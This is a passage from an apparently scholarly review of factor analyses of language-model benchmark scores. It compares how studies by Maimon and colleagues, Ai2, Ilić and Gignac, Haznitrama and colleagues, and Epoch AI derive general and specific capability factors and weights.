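Maimon and colleagues ran their own tests instead of relying on published results. They gave 44 tasks to 60 instruction-tuned models, with three different prompts per task. Most were small open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and the rest included Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o mini. The table below lists their eight factors with some of the tasks that define each one. The last column gives each factor's correlation with ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers.

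| Factor | Defining tasks (loading) | Correlation with Arena |
|---|---|---|
| **General language understanding** | spotting paraphrases (0.86), film review sentiment (0.83) | 0.70 |
| **Entailment and bias** | QNLI (0.92), RTE (0.89), BBQ (0.73), MMLU (0.64) | −0.81 |
| **Long-document comprehension** | CoQA (0.88), XSum (0.86) | 0.42 |
| **Truthful instruction following** | written answers to TruthfulQA | 0.25 |
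| **Specialist question answering** | BoolQ (0.84), MedQA (0.80) | 0.65 |
| **Social and ethical judgement** | CivilComments (0.38), MMLU (0.33) | 0.39 |
| **Precision and fidelity** | SQuALITY (0.78), Math (0.49) | 0.12 |
| **Graduate-level reasoning** | GPQA (0.68), synthetic reasoning (0.42) | 0.29 |

The Kaiser rule and the 85% requirement gave eight factors, but Maimon and colleagues also tried six, seven, nine and ten. With fewer than eight, some skills merged or disappeared, and with more, the extra factors were redundant. They describe eight as a balance between statistical support, robustness and ease of interpretation, and do not claim that it is the only correct number.

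They also analysed MTEB, a leaderboard for models that turn text into lists of numbers for searching and sorting, and kept six factors. The sixth had a larger eigenvalue than random data would give, but they called it "Residual Skills" because its loadings were weak and had no common theme that would identify it with a recognisable ability.

The eight main factors have names that sound like abilities, but some of the results don't fit the names well. Models that did better on RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, tended to have lower Arena ratings (correlation −0.83). Maimon and colleagues suggest that models trained for formal entailment and bias avoidance give cautious, rigid answers that people dislike. But the top-scoring models on this factor include Falcon-7B-Instruct and Koala, which are weak by most other measures.

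How the researchers collected the scores might explain part of this. They kept refining each task's instructions until at least 70% of the answers from each of ten models were in a valid format, and then admitted further models if at least half of their answers were valid. A capable model could lose marks for writing a paragraph when the task called for a single word. Maimon and colleagues report that tasks tend to cluster by output format, with classification tasks on some factors and text generation on others. They also found that difficulty often mattered more than subject matter. Easy tasks, on which most models did well, mostly fell on the first factor. One would expect both patterns if the factors partly reflected how the tasks were set and scored.

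A few models may also strongly influence these results, as they did in the 2023 study. Gemini 1.5 Pro is 5.2 standard deviations above average on truthful instruction following, so in a sample of 60 it alone accounts for nearly half of the factor's variance. On graduate-level reasoning, the top two models are Claude 3.5 Haiku and Pythia-Chat-7B. Maimon and colleagues attribute Pythia-Chat-7B's high score to training on scientific texts and questions. Another possibility is that most small models do so badly on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, that the differences between them are largely noise.

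### Factor scores, PCA and human ratings

Maimon and colleagues used the Arena ratings to check whether their factors capture something people notice. For the 13 models that had ratings, they averaged each model's eight factor scores and compared the resulting ranking with the Arena's. The rank correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.28 when they used PCA instead of factor analysis. They concluded that PCA mixes shared performance with quirks of individual tasks.

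A plain average of the task scores did better than either, at about 0.86. A single task, HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, reached about 0.97. Maimon and colleagues reply that the Arena rewards a narrow set of skills and undervalues precision and deep reasoning, so close agreement with it is not the goal. They may be right, but then low agreement is also a weak argument against PCA. The sample also has only 13 models, so a correlation of 0.73 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.9, and one of 0.28 has an interval of roughly −0.3 to 0.7.

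Another problem with the PCA figure is that each component's direction is arbitrary, yet reversing one changes the average of the eight component scores. When most tasks correlate positively, the first component is close to a plain average, so a high score on it means good performance. Later components must be uncorrelated with the first, so they mix positive and negative weights. A high score on one of them means something like "better at summarization than at arithmetic", and neither direction represents better performance overall.

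A simple example shows how much this can matter. Take eight uncorrelated components with equal variance. Ignoring signs, suppose that the Arena ratings correlate at 0.7 with the first and at 0.2 with each of the other seven. The correlation between the ratings and the average of the components is the sum of the eight correlations divided by √8:

- If all the correlations are positive, it is 2.1 / 2.83 = 0.74.
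- If three of the seven small ones are negative, it is 0.9 / 2.83 = 0.32.
- If four are negative, it is 0.5 / 2.83 = 0.18.

Choosing the signs at random would therefore typically give a value near the reported 0.28, even if the components contained plenty of information about the ratings. Maimon and colleagues note that PCA loadings are unique only up to sign, but they describe no rule for choosing the signs before averaging. This problem affects the rotated factors less because most of their large loadings are positive. Until someone repeats the calculation with a stated rule, we can conclude little about PCA from the 0.28.

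Rotation may also explain some of the other differences between factor analysis and principal component analysis. Model rankings on matching dimensions correlated at only 0.49 to 0.73 between the two methods. Maimon and colleagues applied varimax rotation to the factors, but they argue that rotating principal components defeats their purpose. If they left the components unrotated, their comparison varied both the method and the rotation.

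The weights in the averaged factor score also don't come from data. Each factor gets one-eighth, so social and ethical judgement, on which no task loads above 0.38, counts as much as general language understanding, on which nine tasks load above 0.75. The categories came from the factor analysis, but the researchers weighted them equally, much as Hendrycks and colleagues did with ten abilities from CHC theory.

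### Capabilities that depend on each other

Factor analysis can show that two abilities go together, but not whether one leads to the other. In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025), Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues tried to find which abilities lead to others. They used over 1,500 models and six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of downloadable models.

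Many models on that leaderboard are modified copies of a few base models. If a base model is good at everything, its modified copies will be too, and their abilities will appear connected only because they share a base model. Jin and colleagues treated the base model as a common cause and controlled for it. Their method, Hierarchical Component Analysis, uses the differences between families of models to work out how the underlying capabilities affect each other. They found three capabilities linked in a chain, with general problem-solving ability leading to better instruction following, which in turn leads to better mathematical reasoning.

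The causal directions depend on the assumptions that relationships are linear and that the base model captures the important common causes. A developer who prepares training data carefully might improve both instruction following and mathematics, and it could then look as if one caused the other. A more direct test would be to train some models only on instruction following and then test their mathematics.

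If the chain is real, variance-based weights can be badly misleading. Suppose that neighbouring links correlate at 0.8, so that general problem-solving and mathematics correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A one-factor model fits these correlations perfectly, with these loadings:

| | Loading | Uniqueness | Scoring weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| **General problem-solving** | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0% |
| **Instruction following** | 1.0 | 0 | 100% |
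| **Mathematics** | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0% |

Instruction following gets all the weight because it is in the middle of the chain and so correlates most strongly with the other two abilities. General problem-solving drives the others, but an analyst could not learn this from the correlations alone.

### Two dimensions from individual questions

The most recent analysis starts from single questions instead of benchmark totals. In September 2026 the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research organisation known as Ai2, published *BenchMIRT* (2026), which extends item response theory to several abilities. Leaving guessing aside, the usual form with two abilities gives the chance of a correct answer as

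p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ − β)))

A model has two abilities, θ₁ and θ₂, and each question has weights α₁ and α₂, which set how much each ability helps. Since the terms α₁θ₁ and α₂θ₂ are added, strength in one ability can make up for weakness in the other.

Ai2 fitted its method to the results of 100 open-weight models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, without telling it what any benchmark was for. Two main dimensions emerged, which Ai2 named general reasoning and safety. Repeating the analysis from scratch gave the same two. The correlations between benchmark scores and the two dimensions include these:

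| Benchmark | Intended purpose | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MMLU-Pro** | reasoning | 0.97 | −0.21 |
| **IFEval** | reasoning | 0.72 | −0.34 |
| **MATH** | reasoning | 0.70 | −0.41 |
| **HarmBench** | safety | 0.32 | −0.90 |
| **XSTest** | safety | 0.46 | −0.53 |
| **BBQ** | safety | 0.85 | −0.06 |
| **WMDP** | safety | −0.89 | 0.21 |

Models that do better on HarmBench, which tests whether they refuse harmful requests, get lower scores on the "safety" dimension. The direction of the dimension is arbitrary, so this doesn't affect comparisons between benchmarks. But adding the two ability scores without reversing the safety score would reward models for complying with harmful requests.

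Two of the safety benchmarks mostly track reasoning. BBQ questions describe a situation, such as a grandson and a grandfather trying to book a ride, and a model has to keep track of who did what to avoid a stereotype. Giving weight to BBQ therefore adds weight to reasoning. WMDP tests for dangerous knowledge about subjects such as biological weapons and gives higher scores to models that know less, so better reasoners score lower. Some benchmarks also measure a mixture of things. For example, HarmBench's questions about reproducing copyrighted text have much less to do with safety than its other questions.

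The two dimensions reflect the choice of benchmarks, as Ai2 acknowledges. Ten of the 16 benchmarks were about safety, and the other six came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, where Jin and colleagues found three separate capabilities. Alongside ten safety tests, the differences between those six benchmarks mattered less, and the six merged into one dimension. Some division remains, since IFEval, which tests instruction following, and MATH are less closely tied to general reasoning than MMLU-Pro is.

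BenchMIRT predicted with 79% accuracy whether a model would answer an unseen question correctly, compared with 70% for a simpler method that assumed the model would do as well on each question as on the benchmark overall. However, the plain average score was slightly better for ranking models on unseen questions. In both this study and the Arena comparison, the more elaborate method revealed more about the structure of the scores but ranked models no better than a simple average.

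The models in Ai2's data all date from March 2025 or earlier, so none of these analyses covers today's strongest systems. Another concern is that Ai2 had only 100 models for 34,000 questions, whereas a human exam might have thousands of test-takers and dozens of questions. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often differ from the human test data for which psychologists designed these methods.

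### Who names the factors

Factor analysis produces columns of loadings, and people or language models then name the factors. An AGI definition depends on these names because it assigns weights to abilities such as reasoning and memory, so someone has to decide which factor corresponds to which ability.

In the 2023 study, Ryan Burnell labelled each task with the main ability it seemed to require, and the team named each factor after the labels of the tasks that loaded on it. For 19 of the 27 tasks, the label matches the name of the factor the task loads on most strongly. The names are therefore reasonable summaries, but they depend on one person's reading of the tasks, and Burnell and colleagues describe such interpretations as inherently somewhat subjective.

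Maimon and colleagues had language models do much of the naming:

1. For each factor, they selected the tasks whose loadings, ignoring signs, were at least one standard deviation above that factor's average.
2. They gave language models the loadings and a short description of each task, and asked for a name for each skill.
3. They reviewed the suggestions and refined them by hand.

They found that changing the wording of the request led to the same interpretations. This consistency doesn't show that the names are correct, since the language models were always given the same task descriptions. The selection rule is also relative to each factor, so it always finds some "defining" tasks, even for a factor with no strong loadings. And the request described the factors as skills, without offering the option of answering that a factor reflected answer format or nothing in particular.

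Comparing the studies shows how little the names settle. The figures here are loadings for the first two studies and correlations for Ai2:

| Benchmark | Burnell and colleagues | Maimon and colleagues | Ai2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **BBQ** | reasoning (1.01) | entailment and bias (0.73) | general reasoning (0.85) |
| **GSM8K** | reasoning (0.96) | specialist question answering (0.46) | – |
| **MATH** | reasoning (0.86) | precision and fidelity (0.49) | general reasoning (0.70) |
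| **XSum** | comprehension (0.91) | long-document comprehension (0.86) | – |
| **Film review sentiment** | comprehension (0.84) | general language understanding (0.83) | – |
| **BoolQ** | comprehension (0.72) | specialist question answering (0.84) | – |

Comprehension seems to be a broad factor that splits into narrower ones in a larger battery, and Maimon and colleagues interpret the relationship between the two studies this way. Reasoning tasks, however, are spread across largely unrelated factors, and neither of the two mathematics tests loads mainly on the factor called graduate-level reasoning. Factor names can also change when other researchers report them. Maimon and colleagues call the three factors of the 2023 study linguistic understanding, reasoning and memorization, although Burnell and colleagues had called the last one language modelling.

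Human testing has the same weakness. *Alignment Between Factor Names and Item Texts in Psychological Assessments*, a study of questionnaires from the international PISA survey of school students, notes that a small group of experts usually chooses the factor names and that a name can be too broad or too narrow for the questions it covers.

A better safeguard is to ask people who don't know what the researchers hope to find. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) does this for personality and attitude questionnaires given to language models. The main component seemed to concern claims to have an inner life. Three psychology students, who knew neither the hypothesis nor the models' answers, rated how much each of 289 questions was about inner experience. Their ratings correlated at only 0.23 with how strongly each question was tied to the component, so the interpretation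 explained only a small part of the component's pattern.

Subject experts can also help explain patterns in the results. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* compares six chatbots with human learners on a chemistry test and a university entrance exam, and identifies questions on which the chatbots did unexpectedly well or badly. Experts then looked for what those questions had in common. However, they knew which questions the statistical analysis had selected, so they were explaining a pattern after seeing it.

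Researchers can avoid this by naming the factors first. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of HarmBench, specifies in advance which questions should belong to which factor. One version has three factors based on how models respond, and another has seven based on HarmBench's own subject areas. The audit fits its factor models to 80% of the responses and tests how well they predict the other 20%, using five different splits. If the named factors predict about as well as factors found without any labels, the names have some support. The audit also estimates how strongly the named factors correlate. Two factors with a correlation near 1 are practically interchangeable, so giving each its own weight in a total would count the same ability twice.

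## Analyses that find one dominant general factor

Other researchers have analysed the same kind of table and found one factor much larger than the rest. The largest early analysis came from psychology. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) asked whether language models show a positive manifold, as people do, and whether their abilities form the same groups as in CHC theory. The language models they tested are now obsolete, but they published every correlation, so a reader can see why the analysis came out as it did.

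### Twelve tests and four human abilities

In March 2024, Ilić and Gignac downloaded results for 3,862 models from Hugging Face. Many were near-copies of each other, so the researchers reduced the set in stages. A clustering algorithm cut the number to 2,680. Three months later, 264 of these had disappeared from the site and one model had two entries, which left 2,415. Finally, they removed duplicates, which left 591. They counted two models as duplicates if both had the same number of parameters and 20 or fewer single-character edits would turn one name into the other.

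The rule about names could discard unrelated models, because any two names shorter than 20 characters are within 20 edits of each other. It could also keep two modified copies of one base model if their owners gave them long and different names. The results were very similar with 591, 1,599 and 2,415 models, so the exact cut-off doesn't seem to matter much, but all three samples may contain many related models.

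The researchers chose 12 tests and assigned three to each of four CHC abilities. The averages in this table follow from their published correlations:

| CHC ability | Tests | Average correlation with each other | Average correlation with the other nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fluid reasoning** | HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation of a scene), GSM8K, elementary mathematics | 0.55 | 0.68 |
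| **Quantitative knowledge** | three sets of mathematics questions | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| **Reading and writing** | Winogrande (working out what a sentence refers to), European history, US history | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| **Specialist knowledge** | law and ethics, health, miscellaneous | 0.98 | 0.79 |

All 66 correlations among the 12 tests were positive, and they averaged 0.73, which is a very strong positive manifold. However, the battery is narrower than the number of tests suggests, because nine of them consist of questions from a single benchmark, MMLU, and three of those nine draw on the same set of elementary mathematics questions.

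Ilić and Gignac planned a model with a general factor above the four abilities. In such a model, the general factor explains part of each ability's variance, and the rest is specific to that ability. The model failed because the best fit made the specific part negative for two of the four abilities, and a variance cannot be negative.

The table suggests why. The three fluid reasoning tests correlate less with each other than with the tests of other abilities. HellaSwag, for example, correlates at only 0.45 with elementary mathematics, another fluid reasoning test, but at 0.95 with Winogrande, which is supposed to measure reading. A rough estimate of the correlation between two abilities is the average correlation between their two groups of tests, divided by the geometric mean of the average correlations within each group. For fluid reasoning and specialist knowledge, this is 0.74 / √(0.55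 × 0.98) = 1.01, slightly above the maximum possible correlation of 1.

This counts against the way the researchers sorted the tests more than against CHC theory. None of the three reasoning tests resembles the pattern puzzles that psychologists use to measure fluid reasoning, and Ilić and Gignac call the three tests acceptable at best.

### The model that fitted

The researchers then explored the data without fixing the groups in advance. Parallel analysis suggested one factor, but a one-factor model fitted poorly. Its Tucker–Lewis index, a measure of fit similar to the comparative fit index, was 0.81, below the minimum of 0.95 they wanted. A two-factor model raised the index only to 0.87 and gave HellaSwag an implausible loading of 1.07, and its factors correlated at 0.78.

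They settled on a bifactor model like the earlier example with a general factor and a separate mathematics factor, except that the narrower factor here combined specialist knowledge with reading. To get an acceptable fit, they also let the leftover variance of three pairs of tests correlate: HellaSwag with Winogrande, European with US history, and two of the mathematics sets. The first two pairs had correlations of 0.95 and 0.97. They found the third through the software's suggestions for improving the fit.

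With these additions, the Tucker–Lewis index reached 0.98. The root mean square error of approximation was 0.089, slightly over the researchers' own limit of 0.08, but they accepted it because the model reproduced the correlations closely. They revised and judged the model on the same data, so the good fit is weaker evidence than if they had specified the model beforehand. Fitting the revised model to new systems would be a fairer test.

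The general factor explained 65.6% of the variance, and the tests had an average loading of 0.81 on it. Ilić and Gignac also report an omega hierarchical of 0.94. This is the share of the variance in a total score that comes from the general factor:

ω = (sum of the general loadings)² / variance of the total

The published figures give a lower value for a total in which all 12 standardised tests count equally. The squared loadings add up to 7.87, so the squared sum of the loadings can be at most 12 × 7.87 = 94.4. The variance of the total is the sum of all entries in the correlation matrix, which is 108.1. The ratio is at most 94.4 / 108.1 = 0.87. That is still high, but it is within the range of the mid to high 0.80s that the researchers give for human intelligence tests.

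The average correlation for models, however, is clearly higher than for humans. Correlations between human ability tests average 0.45 to 0.50, and a general factor usually explains 40% to 50% of the variance. One reason for the difference is measurement error, since people get tired and distracted and human tests are short, while a model can answer thousands of questions. Dividing the correlations by the tests' reliability removes most of this effect. If human tests have a reliability of 0.75 to 0.80, as Ilić and Gignac think they do in practice, the human figure rises to roughly 0.6. The model figure rises to about 0.8, so the gap shrinks only a little.

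The narrow range of tests probably explains more. The six tests of reading and specialist knowledge correlate with each other at 0.94 on average, and the other six at 0.59. Verbal tests from the Wechsler scales, a widely used human intelligence test, correlate at 0.55 to 0.60. Even the comparison with the second six may unfairly favor the models, because those tests are mostly mathematics, but the highest correlations come from tests that are nearly interchangeable.

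Using this factor to set weights would give a large weight to one small test, a set of 53 questions on algebra, statistics and econometrics that had the highest general loading, 0.96. Scoring weights are proportional to loading divided by uniqueness, so this test would get about 11 times the weight of a test with the lowest loading, 0.64, if the general factor were all that either test shared with the others. If its loading were 0.94 instead, its weight relative to the other tests would fall by a third.

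### Ability, intelligence or achievement

In an earlier paper, Gignac and his co-author Eva Szodorai proposed that "artificial general intelligence" should refer to a positive manifold among the abilities of AI systems, rather than to human-level performance. People of every ability level show a positive manifold, they reasoned, so AI systems could have general intelligence while performing poorly at everything. The 591 models, for example, solved on average only 18% of the word problems in GSM8K, yet their scores had a stronger general factor than human scores do. A strong general factor therefore can't show that a system is close to AGI in the sense of matching a well-educated adult.

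Even so, Ilić and Gignac avoided the word "intelligence" and called their factor "artificial general ability". One reason was that they had no tests of spatial ability, and they expect real general intelligence to show up in both verbal and spatial tests. The other was that Gignac and Szodorai define intelligence as the capacity to complete tasks that are new to the test-taker, and a language model may have seen similar or identical questions in training. A high score might then reflect what psychologists call achievement, meaning knowledge and skill acquired through practice.

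The correlations can't settle this, because if some developers train on more and better data than others, their models will do better on every test, whether the data taught them to reason or to recall. In 2011, after IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, the psychologist Douglas Detterman suggested a way to find out. Intelligence researchers would write a new set of tests for a computer. At the harder of two levels, its builders could not add data or algorithms after learning what the tests involved. Ilić and Gignac think language models may meet this condition to some extent, because developers know they shouldn't train on benchmarks, but the two researchers leave the question open.

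### One factor in 156 newer models

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) repeated the analysis with more recent models and harder benchmarks. It applied principal axis factoring to the results of 156 models on 10 benchmarks from Artificial Analysis. Parallel analysis suggested one factor, which explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded above 0.76 on it.

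They published the loadings but computed no weights. With one factor, the loadings are enough to work out what the weights would be:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Loading | Scoring weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPQA Diamond** | graduate-level science | 0.943 | 21% |
| **LiveCodeBench** | programming | 0.926 | 16% |
| **SciCode** | scientific programming | 0.922 | 15% |
| **AA-LCR** | reasoning over long documents | 0.875 | 9% |
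| **AIME 2025** | competition mathematics | 0.870 | 9% |
| **IFBench** | following instructions | 0.861 | 8% |
| **Terminal-Bench** | computer tasks on a command line | 0.834 | 7% |
| **MMLU-Pro** | exam questions | 0.825 | 6% |
| **τ-Bench** | customer service with software tools | 0.818 | 6% |
| **Humanity's Last Exam** | very hard questions from many fields | 0.768 | 5% |

The loadings look fairly similar, but GPQA Diamond gets more than four times the weight of Humanity's Last Exam. Three science and programming benchmarks make up half the total weight. Humanity's Last Exam may have the lowest weight because it was too hard for most of the 156 models, so their scores bunched near zero and correlated less with scores on other benchmarks.

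The main purpose of the paper was to test abilities that ordinary benchmarks miss. Its own benchmark, NeuroCognition, adapts three tests that psychologists use on people, including patients:

- **Raven's matrices** show a grid of patterns with one missing, and the test-taker has to complete it.
- **Spatial Working Memory** involves searching boxes for hidden tokens without reopening boxes that can't contain one.
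- **The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test** involves sorting cards by an unstated rule, which changes without warning.

The second and third tests give language models the full history of their moves, so neither measures whether a model can remember its moves by itself. People who took the box test said their mistakes came mainly from forgetting, while models sometimes failed even though they had the full history.

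Across ten models, the average NeuroCognition score correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks (the ten above plus one that uses images). This suggests that the same general factor may also cover the NeuroCognition tests, but with only ten models the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 0.97. The average also hides large differences between tests. For example, the image version of Raven's matrices correlated with the benchmark average at only 0.09.

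The individual scores show how this happened. Qwen3-VL-235B, an open-weight model built to process images, solved 49% of the image puzzles, compared with 36% for GLM 4.6V, another such model, and 28% for GPT-5. People average 81%, and guessing gives 12.5%. Scores on the image puzzles did correlate at 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles, but only six models had scores on both. Gemini 3 Pro led the other five on both benchmarks, by a wide margin on ARC-AGI-2, and leaving it out reduces the correlation to about 0.65.

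Haznitrama and colleagues did not include their tests in the factor analysis, and ten models would be too few for one. If the image results replicate in a larger sample, a battery with several tests of this kind would need a second factor, and a one-factor analysis would give those tests very little weight.

### What the size of a first component tells

Two 2024 papers used PCA similarly. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, reduced the benchmark results of publicly available models to a few components, the first of which measured general capability, and used the components to predict performance on more complex tasks. Ren, Basart and colleagues, in *Safetywashing*, used the first component as a capabilities score and compared safety benchmarks with it. Scores on many safety benchmarks rose with capabilities, so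 a developer could present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety.

It is easy to read too much into a first component like this. When all the correlations in a battery are positive, the first component always has positive weights on every benchmark. Its size mostly restates the average correlation. If n benchmarks all correlate at r, its share of the variance is

(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

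With ten benchmarks, the first principal component explains 55% of the variance if the average correlation is 0.5, and 78% if it is 0.75. If the correlations vary around the same average, the share can only be larger. The loadings in the study of 156 models imply an average correlation of about 0.75, close to the 0.73 that Ilić and Gignac found with almost entirely different models and benchmarks. These studies are solid evidence that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, but they don't show how many distinct abilities produce the pattern.

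### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the best-known score built on this pattern, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, with 0.79 within categories and 0.68 between them. Epoch took this as a reason to design the index with a single capability factor, so the ECI assumes one dimension and does not test for more.

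Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Epoch AI wrote with researchers from Google DeepMind. Developers keep abandoning old benchmarks for new ones, so most models have no score on most benchmarks, and an ordinary factor analysis has trouble with so many gaps. The paper compares its solution to chess ratings, which can rank players who have never played each other because they have opponents in common.

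Each model m has a capability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

This is the item response formula without a guessing rate, applied to whole benchmarks, with the slope as the discrimination parameter. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the benchmark scores alone, then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

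The ECI has no fixed list of weights. To see what takes their place, think of each benchmark as giving its own estimate of a model's capability, found by solving the equation for C. The model's ECI is roughly an average of these estimates, in which each one counts in proportion to

α² × p(1 − p) / σ²

where p is the model's expected score and σ is how noisy the benchmark is. A steep benchmark counts for more and a noisy one for less. Because of p(1 − p), a benchmark counts most for models that score around 50%, and hardly at all for models that score close to 0% or 100%. The weights therefore differ from model to model.

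In Epoch's example, ARC-AGI, an earlier version of the visual puzzles above, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. Both have a difficulty of 145.4. If they are equally noisy, ARC-AGI counts about seven times as much as WeirdML for a model with an ECI of 145.4. On the same assumption, WeirdML counts one and a half times as much as ARC-AGI for a model with an ECI of 166, which is expected to score 99% on ARC-AGI and 84% on WeirdML.

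In November 2026 Epoch switched to a Bayesian version, which gives a range of plausible values for each model and estimates each benchmark's noise separately. The older version minimised squared errors, which, with the same slopes, would have made WeirdML count 16 times as much as ARC-AGI for the model at 166. Epoch made the switch to get better uncertainty estimates, but it also changed how much nearly mastered benchmarks count.

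Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* described an index with nearly 40 benchmarks. According to its *Included benchmarks*, the current version covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, which range from old multiple-choice tests to long software projects. Before fitting, Epoch rescales multiple-choice scores so that guessing earns zero. For benchmarks with known errors, it counts the highest achievable score as 100%. If a model has several settings, such as different amounts of thinking time, Epoch uses only its best score on each benchmark.

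As a basis for defining AGI, the index lacks the maximum and the human reference point that a score out of 100% has. Epoch AI warns that its values are meaningful only in comparison with one another. The index also can't show that a system is good at one thing and bad at another, so Epoch computes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. For these, it keeps the difficulties and slopes and re-estimates each model's capability from the relevant benchmarks alone. In the September 2026 scores listed on Epoch AI's *Alexander Barry* page, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164, but Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164.

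### Why the number of factors differs

The main analyses so far compare as follows:

| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Rule for the number of factors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Burnell and colleagues** | 29 | 27 | Hull method | three correlated factors |
| **Maimon and colleagues** | 60 | 44 | Kaiser rule, plus 85% of variance | eight uncorrelated factors |
| **Ai2** | 100 | 16 | strongest dimensions across single questions | two main dimensions |
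| **Ilić and Gignac** | 591 | 12 | parallel analysis, then revision | a general factor and a narrower one |
| **Haznitrama and colleagues** | 156 | 10 | parallel analysis | one factor |
| **Epoch AI** | 264 | 59 | fixed in advance | one factor |

Much of the disagreement is about how to describe the same pattern. The tasks that Burnell and colleagues analysed had an average correlation of 0.56, so by the formula above, an unrotated first component would explain at least 58% of the variance. That is more than the general factor usually explains in human tests. Burnell and colleagues reported three factors because they rotated the solution and didn't place a general factor above the three.

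A general factor would reproduce all three published correlations between the factors if comprehension loaded 1.00 on it, reasoning 0.51 and language modelling 0.43, so it would be almost identical to comprehension. Scoring weights based on it would put nearly all the weight on comprehension, compared with 41% under shares of explained variance. The exact figures aren't reliable with only 29 models, but the choice between three correlated factors and a general factor clearly affects the weights more than the fit.

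Maimon and colleagues went further in the same direction by using varimax, which made a general factor unlikely to appear in their results even if the data contained a large one.

The Kaiser rule tends to keep too many factors, while parallel analysis can keep too few when one factor is very strong. In the study of 156 models, ten standardised benchmarks have a total variance of 10, and the first component accounts for at least 7.7 of it, leaving at most 2.3 for the other nine. In random data of that size, the second-largest eigenvalue would be around 1.3, so a second factor would pass only if it captured more than half of the remaining variance. Several smaller abilities could easily fail this test. Ilić and Gignac encountered this problem when parallel analysis indicated one factor but a one-factor model fitted badly.

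A broader battery can also reveal more factors, as Ai2's safety dimension illustrates. Separating an ability from the quirks of a single test usually takes about three benchmarks. Maimon and colleagues used 44 tasks, including summarisation, sentiment and social bias. The ten benchmarks from Artificial Analysis mostly test difficult reasoning, knowledge and programming, and nine of the 12 tests in the 2024 study came from MMLU.

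The range of models tested also affects how dominant the general factor looks. Suppose each benchmark score is the sum of a model's overall strength and an independent part specific to that benchmark, which has a standard deviation of 10 points. If overall strength has a standard deviation of 20 points, two benchmarks correlate at 400 / (400 + 100) = 0.80. In a group of more similar models, where overall strength has a standard deviation of only 5 points, they correlate at 25 / (25 + 100) = 0.20. The general factor therefore seems dominant in the first group and weak in the second, even though scores depend on overall strength in the same way in both.

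A single dimension may no longer fit the results once people are added to the sample. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, adds nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, to data much like Epoch's. Most people score almost perfectly on ARC-AGI and barely better than chance on GPQA, while many models show the opposite pattern. No single scale can rank the two benchmarks' difficulty correctly for both groups. To fit one, the team had to drop eight benchmarks that people find easy.

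They then tried four dimensions, which they named fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering. This predicted left-out scores much better than one dimension did. But only 6% of the possible scores existed, and repeated runs gave two different sets of dimensions until the team assumed that experts are at least as good as average people at every skill and that new releases of a model tend to improve on old ones. With three dimensions and the same assumptions, repeated runs still gave different results.

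## What the general factor reflects

Weights based on a general factor depend on whatever makes benchmark scores rise together. The correlations alone don't reveal what that is, and there are several candidates:

- Some models have more of a single ability that helps with every task.
- Larger models, which take more computing power to train, do better at everything.
- Newer models do better at everything, because methods and data keep improving.
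- Many benchmarks draw on the same body of internet text, so a model that has learned more of it scores higher on all of them.
- Developers work on many separate abilities at once, and those with the most resources make more progress on all of them.

More than one of these explanations could be true, and they have different consequences for an AGI score. If the factor is an ability, a high weight means that a benchmark measures that ability well, but if the factor mostly reflects developers' budgets, it means that the benchmark responds to spending.

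### Three explanations from human testing

Psychologists have argued for over a century about what the general factor reflects. In 1904 Charles Spearman proposed that scores on different tests correlate because people use the same general intelligence on all of them, which he thought of as a kind of mental energy. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that the same correlations could arise without a general intelligence. In his account, the mind has many small, independent elements, each test draws on a sample of them, and two tests correlate because their samples overlap.

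Thomson's explanation can reproduce the earlier example with two mathematics tests, A and B, and a memory test, C. If one test draws on a random share p of the elements and another on a random share q, their expected correlation is √(pq). Suppose A and B each draw on 80% of the elements and C on 45%:

- A and B: √(0.80 × 0.80) = 0.8
- A and C, or B and C: √(0.80 × 0.45) = 0.6

These are exactly the correlations in the example, so a one-factor analysis again gives A and B 44% of the weight each and C 12%. But there is no general ability here, and A has a higher weight than C only because it draws on more of the elements.

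Han van der Maas and colleagues added a third explanation, mutualism, in 2006. Abilities start out unrelated but help each other grow, as when better reading makes it easier to learn history. Say that two abilities would reach the independent levels K₁ and K₂ on their own, and that each also gains half a point for every point of the other:

x₁ = K₁ + 0.5x₂ and x₂ = K₂ + 0.5x₁

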